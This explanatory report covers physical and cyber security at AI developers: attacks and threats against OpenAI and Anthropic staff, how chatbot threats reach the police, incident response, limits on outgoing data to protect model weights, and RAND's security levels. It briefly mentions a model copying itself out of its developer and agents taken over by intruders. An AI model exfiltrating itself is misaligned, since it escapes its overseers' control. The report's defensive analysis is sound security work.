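Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty. He faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, and two federal charges, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. Prosecutors allege that he tried to kill Altman and a guard at the house. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, and the federal charge over the fire attacks carries five to 20 years. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026), the U.S. attorney said that prosecutors would treat the attacks as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy by force.

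Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quotes his public defender calling the case "a property crime at best". The two sides also disagree about his mental health. The district attorney said in April that she had seen no evidence of mental illness, and in May the judge granted a defence request for an evaluation, as Newsday (2026) reported. By July the court had heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, meaning treatment in place of prosecution. His lawyers were not asking for diversion then, but said he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At the end of October, Lin still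 described him as an accused man who had pleaded not guilty.

Police booked the two people from the car for negligent discharge of a firearm. That offence does not require an intended victim, and a booking records what the police suspect, not what prosecutors decide to charge. This evidence does not justify counting the shot as a second attempt on Altman's life.

### The man in Anthropic's lobby

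On 15 April, three days after the shooting, the man with the envelope slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind someone with a badge to warn that an executive would be killed. The incident ended without force or an arrest, according to Il Post, so there was no criminal case.

The door failed to stop tailgating, the security term for following someone through an entrance. Tailgating works because most people find it rude to shut a door in a stranger's face. OpenAI had warned its staff about it five days earlier. A warning helps, but if 1,000 people come in each morning and 99% of them remember it, ten still hold the door. A turnstile that admits one person per swipe, or a guard who stands in front of the badge reader instead of behind it, does not rely on employees being willing to shut out a stranger.

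The guard in the lobby was the second layer of security, and seems to have worked. What happened next is not public. Under a good procedure, someone would have called the executive, kept the envelope the man was carrying and saved the camera footage, because the man might have been telling the truth about a threat from somebody else.

Doors that admit only staff are also the mildest way to handle a protest. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reports that AI researchers and local people demonstrated at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. A controlled entrance could keep such a crowd out without anyone having to decide which protesters were dangerous.

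### Guards who work for someone else

Many of the guards at these offices work for contractors such as Allied Universal, Securitas and GardaWorld rather than for the AI companies (The News International, *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike*, 2026). This arrangement caused problems in 2026, when security workers at OpenAI and Anthropic authorized a strike.

Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to stay at home on Monday 24 and Tuesday 25 August after Allied Universal warned that its guards might walk out. The guards' union said it had neither authorised a strike nor threatened one for that week, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home*. The guards voted to strike on 2 September, more than a week after Anthropic's email, although Boguslaw connects the two. That day, about 80 guards and union representatives met outside a San Francisco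 skyscraper and complained of low pay, poor training, understaffing and no health cover for their families, as reported by Jones (2026), in *SF security guards for Big Tech authorize strike, demand living wage*.

The union then gave 72 hours' notice of a strike from 4:30 a.m. on Friday 18 September. It said its members guard the offices of companies including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头“看门人”要罢工，办公室可能被迫关闭* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Business Insider*'s reporting. This time the strike went ahead, and thousands of guards across California walked out to demand a path to a $30 minimum wage and better benefits, after months of talks with 15 contractors and other employers, KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026) reported.

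Anthropic emptied its offices for a strike that did not happen. TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home* called this a smart precaution, and it probably was. Anthropic generally asks employees to be in the office only a quarter of the time, so two days at home caused little disruption, and leaving a lobby unguarded four months after the April incident could have led to serious harm. But Anthropic was relying on a contractor in a pay dispute for information about its own guards, and the guards' union contradicted the contractor. A company in that position could ask the union directly for notice or employ enough guards itself to cover the main entrance for a day, and neither would be expensive compared with closing an office.

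Training is the more lasting problem. California requires licensed guards to take 32 hours of training within six months of registering, plus eight hours a year on the use of force and powers of arrest. KQED's *Northern California Security Officers Campaign for Better Wages, Training* (2026) reports that most of the training happens online, with few chances to ask questions. A guard who has to respond to a threat, such as a man carrying kerosene, may have had less than a week of formal instruction. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* describes those who confronted Moreno-Gama as company guards, which could mean OpenAI employees or contractors posted there.

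### What executive protection costs

Anthropic's filing for its public share offering shows what it spends on personal security for executives, the most expensive kind of protection. In 2025 it spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei, more than four times his base salary of $654,167, and $1.29 million guarding Daniela Amodei. The money went on bodyguards, home surveillance and cars with drivers. Anthropic paid another $97,055 for private flights that it said Dario's security programme required. It did not disclose its 2024 spending, so outsiders can't tell whether the cost jumped as threats grew. The $4.04 million spent guarding the two Amodeis would pay the wages for about 15 round-the-clock guard posts at $30 an hour.

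The board cited security studies, media attention and "bona fide business-related, heightened security concerns". The last phrase closely resembles the wording of federal tax rules, which treat protection as a business expense, and not as taxable income for the executive, if there is a genuine business-related security concern. An independent security study helps a company meet that test. The concern may well be real, but the phrase is weak evidence of any particular threat, because a company would have reason to use it either way.

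Anthropic said its measures were comparable to those at other well-known technology companies, but Meta spends much more. It reported about $8.5 million in direct security costs for Mark Zuckerberg in 2025 and a $14 million allowance for further protection for him and his family. With private flights, the total was $25.1 million. Il Post found that nearly 40% of leading technology companies reported spending on executives' security in 2025, up from about 27% four years earlier.

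These figures exist because American securities rules treat much of this protection as part of an executive's pay, which companies must disclose for their top officers. No similar rule covers other staff, such as receptionists, engineers and support workers, though they receive threats too. In April 2026 someone who had used a false name to seek work at Anthropic allegedly threatened online to hurt its employees' children in revenge for the supposed theft of his work. Police classified it as a terroristic threat but arrested nobody, according to Lin. It is not public whether Anthropic offered those parents guards, cameras or only advice. It would be unreasonable to expect a driver and a bodyguard for every employee, but a company could say what it offers staff who are threatened by name without revealing who has used it.

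### California's workplace violence prevention law

California law gives ordinary employees a minimum level of protection. Since 1 July 2024, section 6401.9 of the state's Labor Code has required nearly every employer in the state to keep a written plan for preventing workplace violence. The law covers threats as well as attacks, including threats made in text messages or online posts. A statement counts as a threat if it conveys, or can reasonably be read as conveying, an intent to cause physical harm or make someone fear it, and if it serves no legitimate purpose.

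The plan has to fit the particular workplace, and staff must be able to read it at any time. It names the people responsible and sets out:

- how employees report a threat to the employer or the police without fear of reprisal, and how they learn the result;
- how the employer will raise the alarm, get help, and evacuate or shelter people;
- how it looks for hazards, corrects them and investigates incidents;
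- how it involves employees in writing the plan and coordinates with other employers on the same site.

The employer must review the plan at least once a year, after any violent incident, and whenever a weakness becomes apparent. A man tailgating into the lobby would reasonably count as a weakness.

The duty to coordinate matters for contract guards. If Allied Universal staffs a lobby in an Anthropic building, both employers have duties there, and the plan should explain how the guards get their training and how the two companies record incidents. The law requires training for employees when the plan starts and every year after that. Employees must be able to ask questions of someone who knows the plan, so an online course alone is not enough.

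The employer also logs each incident. The entry gives the date, time and place, describes what happened and what kind of person did it (such as a stranger, a customer, a colleague or someone's partner), and records whether anyone called security or the police and what the employer did to protect staff afterwards. It leaves out anything that would identify the people involved. The employer keeps the log and its records of hazards and investigations for five years, and training records for at least one year. Employees and their representatives can ask for the log, the hazard records and the training records, and the employer must provide them free within 15 calendar days. Only the state regulator can demand the investigation files. An engineer at OpenAI could therefore find out how many incidents the company logged in April 2026, though perhaps not what its investigators concluded about those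 83 minutes.

The law applies to violence in a place of employment, so it clearly covers Moreno-Gama's attack on the headquarters doors. Whether it covers his attack on the house is less clear, because the house was a workplace for the guard posted there but perhaps not for Altman. It is even less clear whether the law covers a threat typed into Claude by a man in another state, although an employee who reads it at her desk has a fair argument that it reached her at work. The law also exempts people who work remotely from a place of their own choosing that the employer doesn't control, so many employees lose its protection while they work from home because their company sent them there for safety.

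The duties described here come from the statute, and some of the detail may change soon. The legislature told the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, to propose fuller standards by 1 December 2025, and gave the board that adopts such standards until 31 December 2026 to approve them.

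## Reporting threats to the police

California's workplace law requires employers to plan for threats and log them, but lets them decide whether to call the police. When a user types a threat into a chatbot, software flags the message, a person reads it, and someone with authority decides whether to give the police the user's name.

### From flag to referral

OpenAI published the fuller account of this route in April 2026. The company flags messages with software that includes classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. A reviewer then considers the flagged message, the surrounding conversation, and the user's past behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or pass the case up for closer review.

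Most breaches lead to a ban at worst. OpenAI describes most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, as between itself and the user, who can appeal. Only cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to investigators, who rate the risk against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if the risk looks imminent and credible. Since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it can refer users to the police even if they haven't specified a target, a weapon or a date. OpenAI mentions no appeal against a referral, and it is hard to see how one could work, because warning the user beforehand could put officers in danger.

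The best public description of how Anthropic reports threats to the police comes from a Florida arrest report. Investigators wrote that the company's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and that severe statements went to a human review team, which contacted law enforcement (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). Their description of Anthropic's software may be imprecise. But if the platform relies heavily on key phrases, the reviewers must be dismissing a lot of harmless text, such as jokes, song lyrics and crime fiction.

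Police who want more information after a referral have to request it. Anthropic's *Law Enforcement Requests* instructs officers to email the company with their agency's name and address and a contact person. The company's retention rules determine what data it still holds by then. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep consumer chats for five years unless the user opted out of having them used for training, The Stack reported. A detective with a warrant might therefore be able to read a conversation years after it took place.

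### Which thresholds are public

OpenAI's public threshold is the "imminent and credible" test, but its statement leaves out the structured criteria that investigators use to apply it.

Anthropic has three public formulas, and they don't match:

- Its privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, allows it to share personal data with police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property", according to Constantin.
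- Its policy on government requests makes an exception only for imminent physical harm or death.
- Its half-yearly reports on those requests refer to an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury", the wording of federal law.

The privacy policy is by far the least restrictive. It covers threats to property as well as people, and the harm need not be imminent. The invented message mentions the brother's rifle and says that "one of these days" the chief executive won't make it to the car. This is plainly a threat of serious harm to a person, so the privacy policy would allow a report, although it is doubtful that the threat is an emergency.

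None of the three formulas specifies when Anthropic will go to the police unasked. Markus Brinsa, who runs a company and writes about chatbot failures, complains in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that outsiders cannot learn who decides, how fast, against what threshold, or what happens to conversations that fall below it. His complaint is fair, although a company has some reason to keep its exact threshold vague, because a careful attacker could use it to learn what not to type. That reason doesn't justify hiding who decides or how quickly.

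Anthropic's published statistics presumably leave out cases in which the company contacts the police first, because those statistics cover government requests for data. The reports on its transparency pages go back to January 2024, and one shows no emergency requests.

### The emergency-disclosure rule

American law generally does not require a company to report a user's threat, but it restricts what the company can hand over. The main rule is section 2702 of title 18 of the United States Code, part of the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Unless one of the section's listed exceptions applies, a company that offers communication or data-processing services to the public may not voluntarily give its customers' messages to anyone else, or their account records to the government.

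The emergency exception allows a company to disclose information relating to an emergency if three conditions are met. The company must believe in good faith that there is an emergency. The emergency must involve danger of death or serious physical injury to a person, so a threat to an empty building would not qualify. The danger must also require disclosure without delay, which in practice means that waiting for a court order would take too long.

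Section 2702 uses the word "may", so a company that reads a credible threat and does not report it has not broken the section, and the police cannot use the section to compel disclosure. If the company does disclose, turns out to be wrong and is sued by the user, good-faith reliance on the statute is a defence.

A company that doesn't report a threat can still face expensive lawsuits under other laws. British Columbia has sued OpenAI and Altman over Tumbler Ridge, and Florida has sued them over harms that it says include the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026). Because federal law protects companies that make an honest mistake in reporting, but not those that mistakenly stay silent, their lawyers will tend to favour reporting.

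The Act also separates message content from account details. Content is what the user typed and what the chatbot answered. Account details include the user's name, email address, phone number and billing address. Anthropic uses the same division in its reports on government requests. To get content from an unwilling company, police generally need a search warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause, but a subpoena is enough for basic account details. In an emergency, a company may voluntarily disclose both.

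Account details let officers find and visit the person. Officers also need to read what the person wrote to judge whether it was a threat, a bad joke or fiction, and a prosecutor can do very little without that text.

Other exceptions let a company disclose data when there is no emergency, if the user consents or if disclosure is necessary to protect the company's own rights or property. Anthropic could argue that users consented when they accepted its privacy policy, or that a threat to its offices is a threat to its property. When someone sends a threat to the support desk, the company is arguably the recipient and can share the message, just as anyone can show the police a threatening letter. Ordinary chats with Claude are harder to classify, because Congress wrote the Act when email was new and the courts have not settled how it applies to conversations with an AI.

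### The San Francisco police records

Police reports obtained by the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, show how Anthropic has used this discretion. The company made at least nine reports to the city's police in 2026, five of which arose from Claude or support chats. According to The San Francisco Focal, which summarised the records, Anthropic gave the police identifying details about the user in all five cases, even where its own security staff doubted the threat. Three of the five cases are public in some detail.

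In June, a man in Oklahoma who wanted a refund from Anthropic wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. He had spent more than $1,000 on credits to build an app with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but was annoyed by glitches and unable to reach a human. Anthropic reported him, and he later told the Standard that the company "did what it was supposed to do."

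On 29 July, a user told Claude to call 911 and report that 20 pounds of C4, a plastic explosive, was on its way to Anthropic's headquarters for an attack that afternoon. Claude, which cannot make phone calls, replied with the numbers for a suicide helpline and emergency services, although the user had insisted they were not in crisis. When the Standard contacted the user in November, the user declined to answer questions but condemned the damage that AI does to people with "neurodivergent profiles".

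The August message about Dario Amodei and an AR-15 rifle came on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic told officers that the user intended to kill its employees, and a spokesperson later called the case "our safeguards process working as intended", according to Brinsa. The user said he had been joking and told the Standard that he was embarrassed.

| | June: refund dispute | July: bomb message | August: rifle message |
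|---|---|---|---|
| Time from message to report | Not public | One day | Friday afternoon to Tuesday, 9 a.m. |
| What police received | Identifying details | Email address, phone number and P.O. box; the police report also quotes the message | The user's name, but not the messages |
| View of the employee who spoke to police | Credible, but Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma | Not credible, because no attack had occurred | Not worried for his own safety; wanted a record |
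| Known outcome | User kept his account | Unclear whether police arrested anyone | Account banned; no arrest or charge by 4 September |

The delays are the most worrying part. If the July threat had been real, the bomb would have gone off before the police heard of it. Anthropic's offices were closed that week, which made the threat less serious for its staff but not for people in the street outside. In August almost four days passed, including a weekend, which would have given a man with a rifle time to carry out an attack. It is unclear when the software flagged either message, so outsiders can't tell whether the delays came from detecting the threats, reviewing them or deciding what to do. Anthropic's protective intelligence analysts are supposed to be on call day and night, so perhaps the August message did not reach them until after the weekend.

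The delays are also hard to reconcile with the emergency exception. An analyst who reports a threat the day after its deadline, and tells the police he doesn't find it credible, is unlikely to believe that danger to life requires disclosure without delay. Anthropic may have relied on the user's consent or on its right to protect its property, but the exception it used is not publicly known.

Boguslaw reports that Anthropic refused in August to show the police the messages, citing an internal policy. He objects that Anthropic reported a user for his speech and then withheld the evidence. Anthropic may have wanted the police to get a warrant before reading a private conversation. If so, the policy protects privacy in an odd way, because Anthropic gave the police the man's name and claimed he meant to kill people, but withheld the words that might have persuaded them he was joking. A company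 sure enough to name a user to the police as a would-be killer should normally be willing to show them the exchange.

It is also unclear how consistently Anthropic applies that policy. The July police report quotes the user's message in the original capital letters, so somebody must have shown it to the officer or read it out. In December 2026 Radar Digital, a small outlet, reported a similar case in South Korea (*Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*, 2026). According to the article, a man there threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a chat with Claude, and the company gave his messages and user data to the FBI. South Korean police visited him and found nothing dangerous. The emergency exception for message content covers disclosure only to American authorities, which may be why Anthropic went through the FBI.

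Of the three San Francisco cases, Anthropic's staff found only the June threat credible, but the man who made it kept his account. The August user lost his account, although the employee who reported him was not afraid of him. One team may decide on bans and another on police reports, or staff may have sympathised with an angry customer. Anthropic reports some threats to the police even when its own staff do not find them credible.

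### The Florida arrest

At 5:10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude she was going to "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Brinsa writes that about 20 hours later she added that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and by Wednesday 30 September court records listed a felony charge. The sheriff said she told investigators that she used AI like a diary.

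The charge is under Florida Statute 836.10. Sending or posting a written threat of murder, injury, a mass shooting or terrorism is a second-degree felony, which carries up to 15 years in prison. TechSpot explains that another person must be able to view the message, and the case may depend on that condition. It is unclear whether someone who thinks only software will read her words has sent them to anybody. Prosecutors can reply that an Anthropic reviewer did read them, and that the privacy policy allowed the company to pass them on. Under *Counterman* they must also prove recklessness, which is harder if she believed that nobody else would read her words. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment for 2 November.

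The law is part of the reason this report led to an arrest and the San Francisco ones apparently did not. California's section 422 excludes most private chats, because the speaker must intend the threat to reach the victim. The Florida deputies also knew much more than the San Francisco police did in August. Their arrest report sets out what the woman wrote and when, so they had her messages or a close description of them. And she lived in the area, unlike the man in Oklahoma.

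Anthropic's judgement is easier to trust here than in the San Francisco cases, because nobody had threatened its own staff. But the sheriff's office had a conflict of interest, because it was the target, it made the arrest, and one of its intelligence detectives took over the investigation. Sheriff Carmine Marceno used the case to warn users that they are "never truly anonymous". It would have been better for a neighbouring force or the state police to decide whether the woman, who was writing at five in the morning, had committed a felony.

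### Should companies report early?

Police can combine a company's report with information the company doesn't have. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, local police knew of other worrying behaviour by the attacker, according to Mother Jones, while OpenAI had the chats about gun violence. Nobody knows whether combining the two would have saved anyone, but police could have done so only if OpenAI had reported the chats. Even a doubtful report can be useful later. If a second company or a frightened relative calls about the same person, the officer can find the first report and take the call more seriously.

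An early police visit may also end the threats without further action. People showing off to a chatbot will often stop when an officer asks about it, and anyone planning an attack learns that the police have their name. If threats against the company's staff continue, the police report can serve as evidence for a restraining order.

Reporting threats to the police can harm people who were never going to hurt anyone. In the earlier screening example, 13 cases were left after human review. A company that reported all 13 would send police to ten harmless people in order to reach three dangerous ones. Many people would accept that tradeoff if every visit were a calm conversation on the doorstep, but it seems much worse if armed officers arrive at the home of somebody in a mental health crisis.

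Critics raised that danger when they learned that OpenAI might pass chats to the police, according to Briefly's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. They also worried about swatting, in which a hoaxer gets armed police sent to someone else's home. A swatter could open an account in the victim's name and type threats into it. Before naming someone to the police, a company can reduce this risk by checking that the account's login location and payment history fit that person, which should take minutes.

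People in distress may also stop confiding in chatbots if they fear the police will read what they write. They would miss any help the chatbot might have offered, and reviewers would lose a warning sign. For some of these users, it would be better to contact a relative than the police. In April OpenAI said it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user needed support. That might suit someone who uses Claude or ChatGPT as a diary, but it would be a poor way to respond to a user who says he has a rifle and a target.

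The case for early reporting is weakest when the company's own people are the target. The company is then both the complainant and the main witness, and it holds the evidence and chooses what the police see. Its reviewers may know the person under threat, and will probably be more cautious for a colleague than for a stranger. In August, the employee who spoke to the police said the company wanted the incident documented. Most victims of a threat want that too, but the company had the suspect's billing address, which very few victims have.

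The public cases do not prove that Anthropic has a lower threshold for reporting threats against itself. All nine San Francisco reports concern its own staff and offices, but they come from one police department in the company's home city. Its reports about threats to other people, such as the Florida one, would be spread across thousands of police forces. According to a Tom's Hardware report linked by Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), the Florida case was at least the third Claude conversation to reach police since August. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how many users it refers to police and how many of those had threatened the company itself.

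Anthropic was right to call the police in June, when a man with a history of violence threatened to turn up with a pistol. It was also right to call in July, because no company should ignore a bomb threat that includes a specific time, but it should have called that afternoon. The August report was defensible because nobody at Anthropic could know the man was joking, but it came too late to give much protection and left the police with little to check.

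A better procedure would require a decision the same day, including on weekends. Someone not in the threatened group, perhaps an outside lawyer, would apply the threshold the company uses for threats against strangers. The company would give the police the user's exact words and any doubts the analyst had. Section 2702 can allow this if the company acts quickly. On that Friday evening in August, when nobody yet knew whether the rifle existed, Anthropic could reasonably have treated the threat as an emergency and handed over the messages with the name.

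## Responding to outside attacks on systems

A company rarely knows the name or country of someone who breaks into its network, so police usually can't visit the intruder as they can a person who typed a threat into a chatbot. The company has to stop the attack itself while it is still happening. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current version of the standard American guidance, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Private companies are not required to follow it.

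The previous version, from 2012, described incident response as a loop of four phases run by a separate team, because most incidents were over in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues spread the work across the whole organisation and divide it into six functions. Three prepare for an attack (govern, identify and protect) and three deal with one (detect, respond and recover). They also want staff to pass on lessons as soon as they learn them, instead of waiting for a final meeting. In practice, a security team still has to prepare for incidents, detect them, rate their severity, contain them, remove the threat, recover and review what happened.

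### From preparation to review

Suppose an engineer's account at an AI developer starts copying files at 2 a.m. on a Saturday from a server she has never used.

The response to an attack depends largely on preparation. Months earlier, the company's leaders should have approved a policy on who may disconnect a machine or shut down a service, and paid for activity logs, backups and practice runs. Engineers should have listed every server and what it holds. If an attacker is copying files from a server missing from that list, nobody on duty will know whether the files include model weights. If only a vice president may disconnect the server and she is asleep, the copying will continue until somebody wakes her.

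Software then has to detect the copying among a huge number of ordinary events. An analyst in the security operations centre declares an incident if the alert meets criteria that the company set in advance. False alarms are a problem here, as they are in screening hostile messages, because a team that gets hundreds a night may dismiss a real alert. Sometimes an outsider notices the intrusion first, such as a cloud provider that has seen the same intruder at another customer. Nelson and colleagues recommend giving outsiders a way to report what they see and taking their reports seriously.

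The incident handlers, the specialists who run the response, now rate how serious the attack is. They consider how important the server is, what data it holds, what the attack has disrupted, how far the intruder has got, who the intruder seems to be and whether the company could recover. They use the rating to decide which incident to handle first and whether to wake senior managers. Handlers often get the rating wrong because they investigate too narrowly. If they check only the engineer's laptop, they may miss the same intruder on a dozen other machines, where the attack can continue indefinitely.

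Containment means stopping the attack from spreading. Incident handlers can lock a compromised account or isolate a server, and software can do some of this automatically. Leaders may have to approve anything that would interrupt a critical service. Handlers also face a hard choice between acting immediately and watching the intruder for a while. Locking the account immediately limits the loss but alerts the intruder, perhaps before handlers know how the intruder got in. Nelson and colleagues advise consulting lawyers before deliberately letting an intruder continue, since the intruder could reach more systems in the meantime.

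To remove the intruder, engineers delete his software, close the accounts he used and fix the flaws that let him in. They have to do this on every affected machine, because he can return through any they miss.

During recovery, systems return to service, and the owners of each system work with the handlers to confirm that it is running normally. They usually restore it from a backup, but a backup made after the break-in can reinstall the intruder's software. If the handlers can't establish everything a very skilled intruder did, the company may need to replace the hardware as well. Managers who want the service back quickly will be tempted to skip these checks.

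The review produces a written account of the attack, the response and the lessons. Leaders then decide which improvements to pay for. Even if the review identifies the right fix, it can fail if nobody makes sure the fix reaches every machine.

While all this goes on, lawyers check whether a deadline for telling regulators has started to run.

### What is different for AI developers

A developer can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but it cannot recall or disable stolen model weights. Anthropic pointed out in May 2025 that whoever holds the weights can run the model without the protections that the developer applies to its own service. Because the developer can do almost nothing to recover from such a theft, incident handlers should give any suspected copying of weights the highest severity rating before anyone has proved it.

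Containment can be expensive too. Training a large model takes thousands of computers working together, so isolating a few of them may stop the whole job. Suppose a cluster has 50,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. Halting it wastes $100,000 an hour, or $2.4 million a day, plus any work done since the last save. An executive facing that loss will want proof that the alert is real, and the intruder can carry on while she waits for it. The company would do better to decide beforehand how much evidence justifies a halt, and let the person on duty order one.

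Developers also use AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. An agent needs credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, to test code or start a training job. It may log in thousands of times a night, so an intruder using its credentials is hard to spot. Handlers can phone an engineer to ask whether she is copying files, but they can't rely on an agent's answer in the same way, because an intruder who has taken it over may control what it writes. Giving each agent its own short-lived credentials with narrow permissions helps handlers cut off one agent without stopping the rest.

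*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes Google's findings on criminals who use stolen credentials to hijack companies' accounts with AI providers and then resell the access. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and for some the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves. These victims were customers of AI providers, but an agent's credentials inside a developer could be worth far more, because they may help thieves reach unreleased models.

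### How a limit on outgoing data buys time

Model weights are very large, which helps the defender. A developer can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold them, so that copying the weights takes days.

Copying one terabyte of model weights takes about 11.6 days at one megabyte per second, but only about 13 minutes over an ordinary fast connection of 10 gigabits per second. No security team can reliably detect, understand and stop an attack in 13 minutes, but a competent one can hope to do so in 11 days. At the slower speed, if the copying starts early on a Saturday and nobody notices for 48 hours, the thief has about 17% of the file.

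What matters is the total of the time to detect the copying and the time to stop it. A team that needs nine days to notice and four to agree on a shutdown is too late. The 11.6 days also depend on several assumptions:

- Every route out obeys the limit. One forgotten connection defeats it, and so does a person who walks out with a disk.
- The thief cannot raise the limit after taking control of the computers.
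- The thief needs the whole file and cannot shrink it. If half the data is enough, the time falls to 5.8 days.
- The copying uses the full allowance. A patient thief who takes a tenth of it needs 116 days, but his traffic is harder to distinguish from normal use.

The developer must also be able to work within the limit. A limit of one megabyte per second allows roughly 170,000 English words a second. Replies appearing at 15 words a second for 10,000 readers would use nearly all of that, and images or video would quickly exceed it. A tight limit therefore suits a model that the company uses internally much better than a popular product.

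In May 2025, Anthropic introduced limits on data leaving its systems, which it described as "preliminary." It treats unusual outgoing traffic as a warning sign and can block suspicious transfers. It expected the limits to become tight enough over time to make it very difficult to steal model weights undetected, which implies that they were not yet that tight. The limits were among more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights and a rule that staff computers may run only approved programs.

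*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much stricter version. Hardware would enforce the cap, so it would hold even if the intruder controlled the software and nobody noticed the theft. The computers with the weights would sit in a sealed-off part of the network inside a single building, and staff would carry anything too large for the connection on encrypted disks. The draft acknowledges that the cap could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which developers may want to do, and that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that people need.

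Limits on data transfer do not protect small secrets. A page of notes on how to train a better model crosses a one-megabyte-per-second connection in a fraction of a second. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) concerns the methods and know-how that improve AI systems, some of which a person could pass on in a brief conversation or pick up from a glance at a screen.

### RAND's five security levels

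The "SL5" in the draft's title comes from a scale that many people in the field use to compare developers' defences. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published it in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive is a co-author. The levels run from 1 to 5, and each describes the most capable attacker that a developer could probably stop:

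- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional criminals looking for an easy target.
- Level 3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: routine operations by the most capable states.
- Level 5: the top-priority operations of those states.

The top of the scale is far above the middle. For level 5, Thiergart and colleagues imagine an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and the help of a state's existing infrastructure. Few companies in any industry could expect to stop such an operation.

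Developers have said little that would help place them on RAND's scale. Anthropic's 2025 controls mainly target "sophisticated non-state actors", which seems to match level 3. But Anthropic was using its own scale, AI Safety Levels, and its announcement did not claim a RAND level. In the accompanying report, Anthropic wrote that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". Anthropic has stated what the controls are for, but outsiders would have to test them to show whether they succeed.

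In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, but stressed that no public statement confirms this. The estimate is one person's guess, but it fits the other evidence. The group behind the level 5 draft includes security staff from leading developers, and the draft thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief for their contributions. The group wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, which suggests that its members' companies have not reached it yet.

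The date also matters because some of the work is slow. A developer can change a password policy in a week, but may need years to build a shielded building or persuade a chip maker to add protections to its designs. The draft also treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat, but leaves specific defences against that to a later version.

### Attacks that companies have disclosed

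The attacks that AI companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026 look quite different from attempts to steal model weights. Three of OpenAI's notices concern suppliers or shared software, and the company did not report losing a model in any of them.

The first attack hit Mixpanel, a company that measured how people used OpenAI's website for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) reports that the hackers got in with a fraudulent text message. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that they exported names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details, but no chats, passwords or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers.

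OpenAI told the public quickly, a day after Mixpanel gave it the stolen data to examine. But Mixpanel had known of the intrusion for 16 days by then. During that time, people whose details were in the stolen data could have received convincing fake emails from "OpenAI" without any warning. OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. On 19 December it added that the breach had affected some ChatGPT users as well as users of the developer website, though it said it had notified all of them individually in the first round of notices.

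The second attack came through Axios, free software that many programs rely on. Attackers published a malicious version on 31 March 2026, and an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran it. SecurityWeek linked the attack to North Korea and reported that one security firm had found signs of it on 135 machines. OpenAI's process had access to a certificate, a digital seal that Macs use to confirm that an app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway.

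That was the right decision. A certificate is much easier to deal with than model weights, because OpenAI could make the old one useless by cancelling it. OpenAI waited until 8 May to cancel it completely, because an immediate cancellation could have stopped people from installing or opening its existing apps. In the meantime, it worked with Apple to block approval of any new software that carried the old certificate.

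OpenAI traced the problem to two settings. Its process accepted whatever version of a component carried a certain label, instead of requiring one exact version. It also lacked a minimum age for new software, which delays the installation of a new release, perhaps by a few days, so that others have time to discover whether it is malicious.

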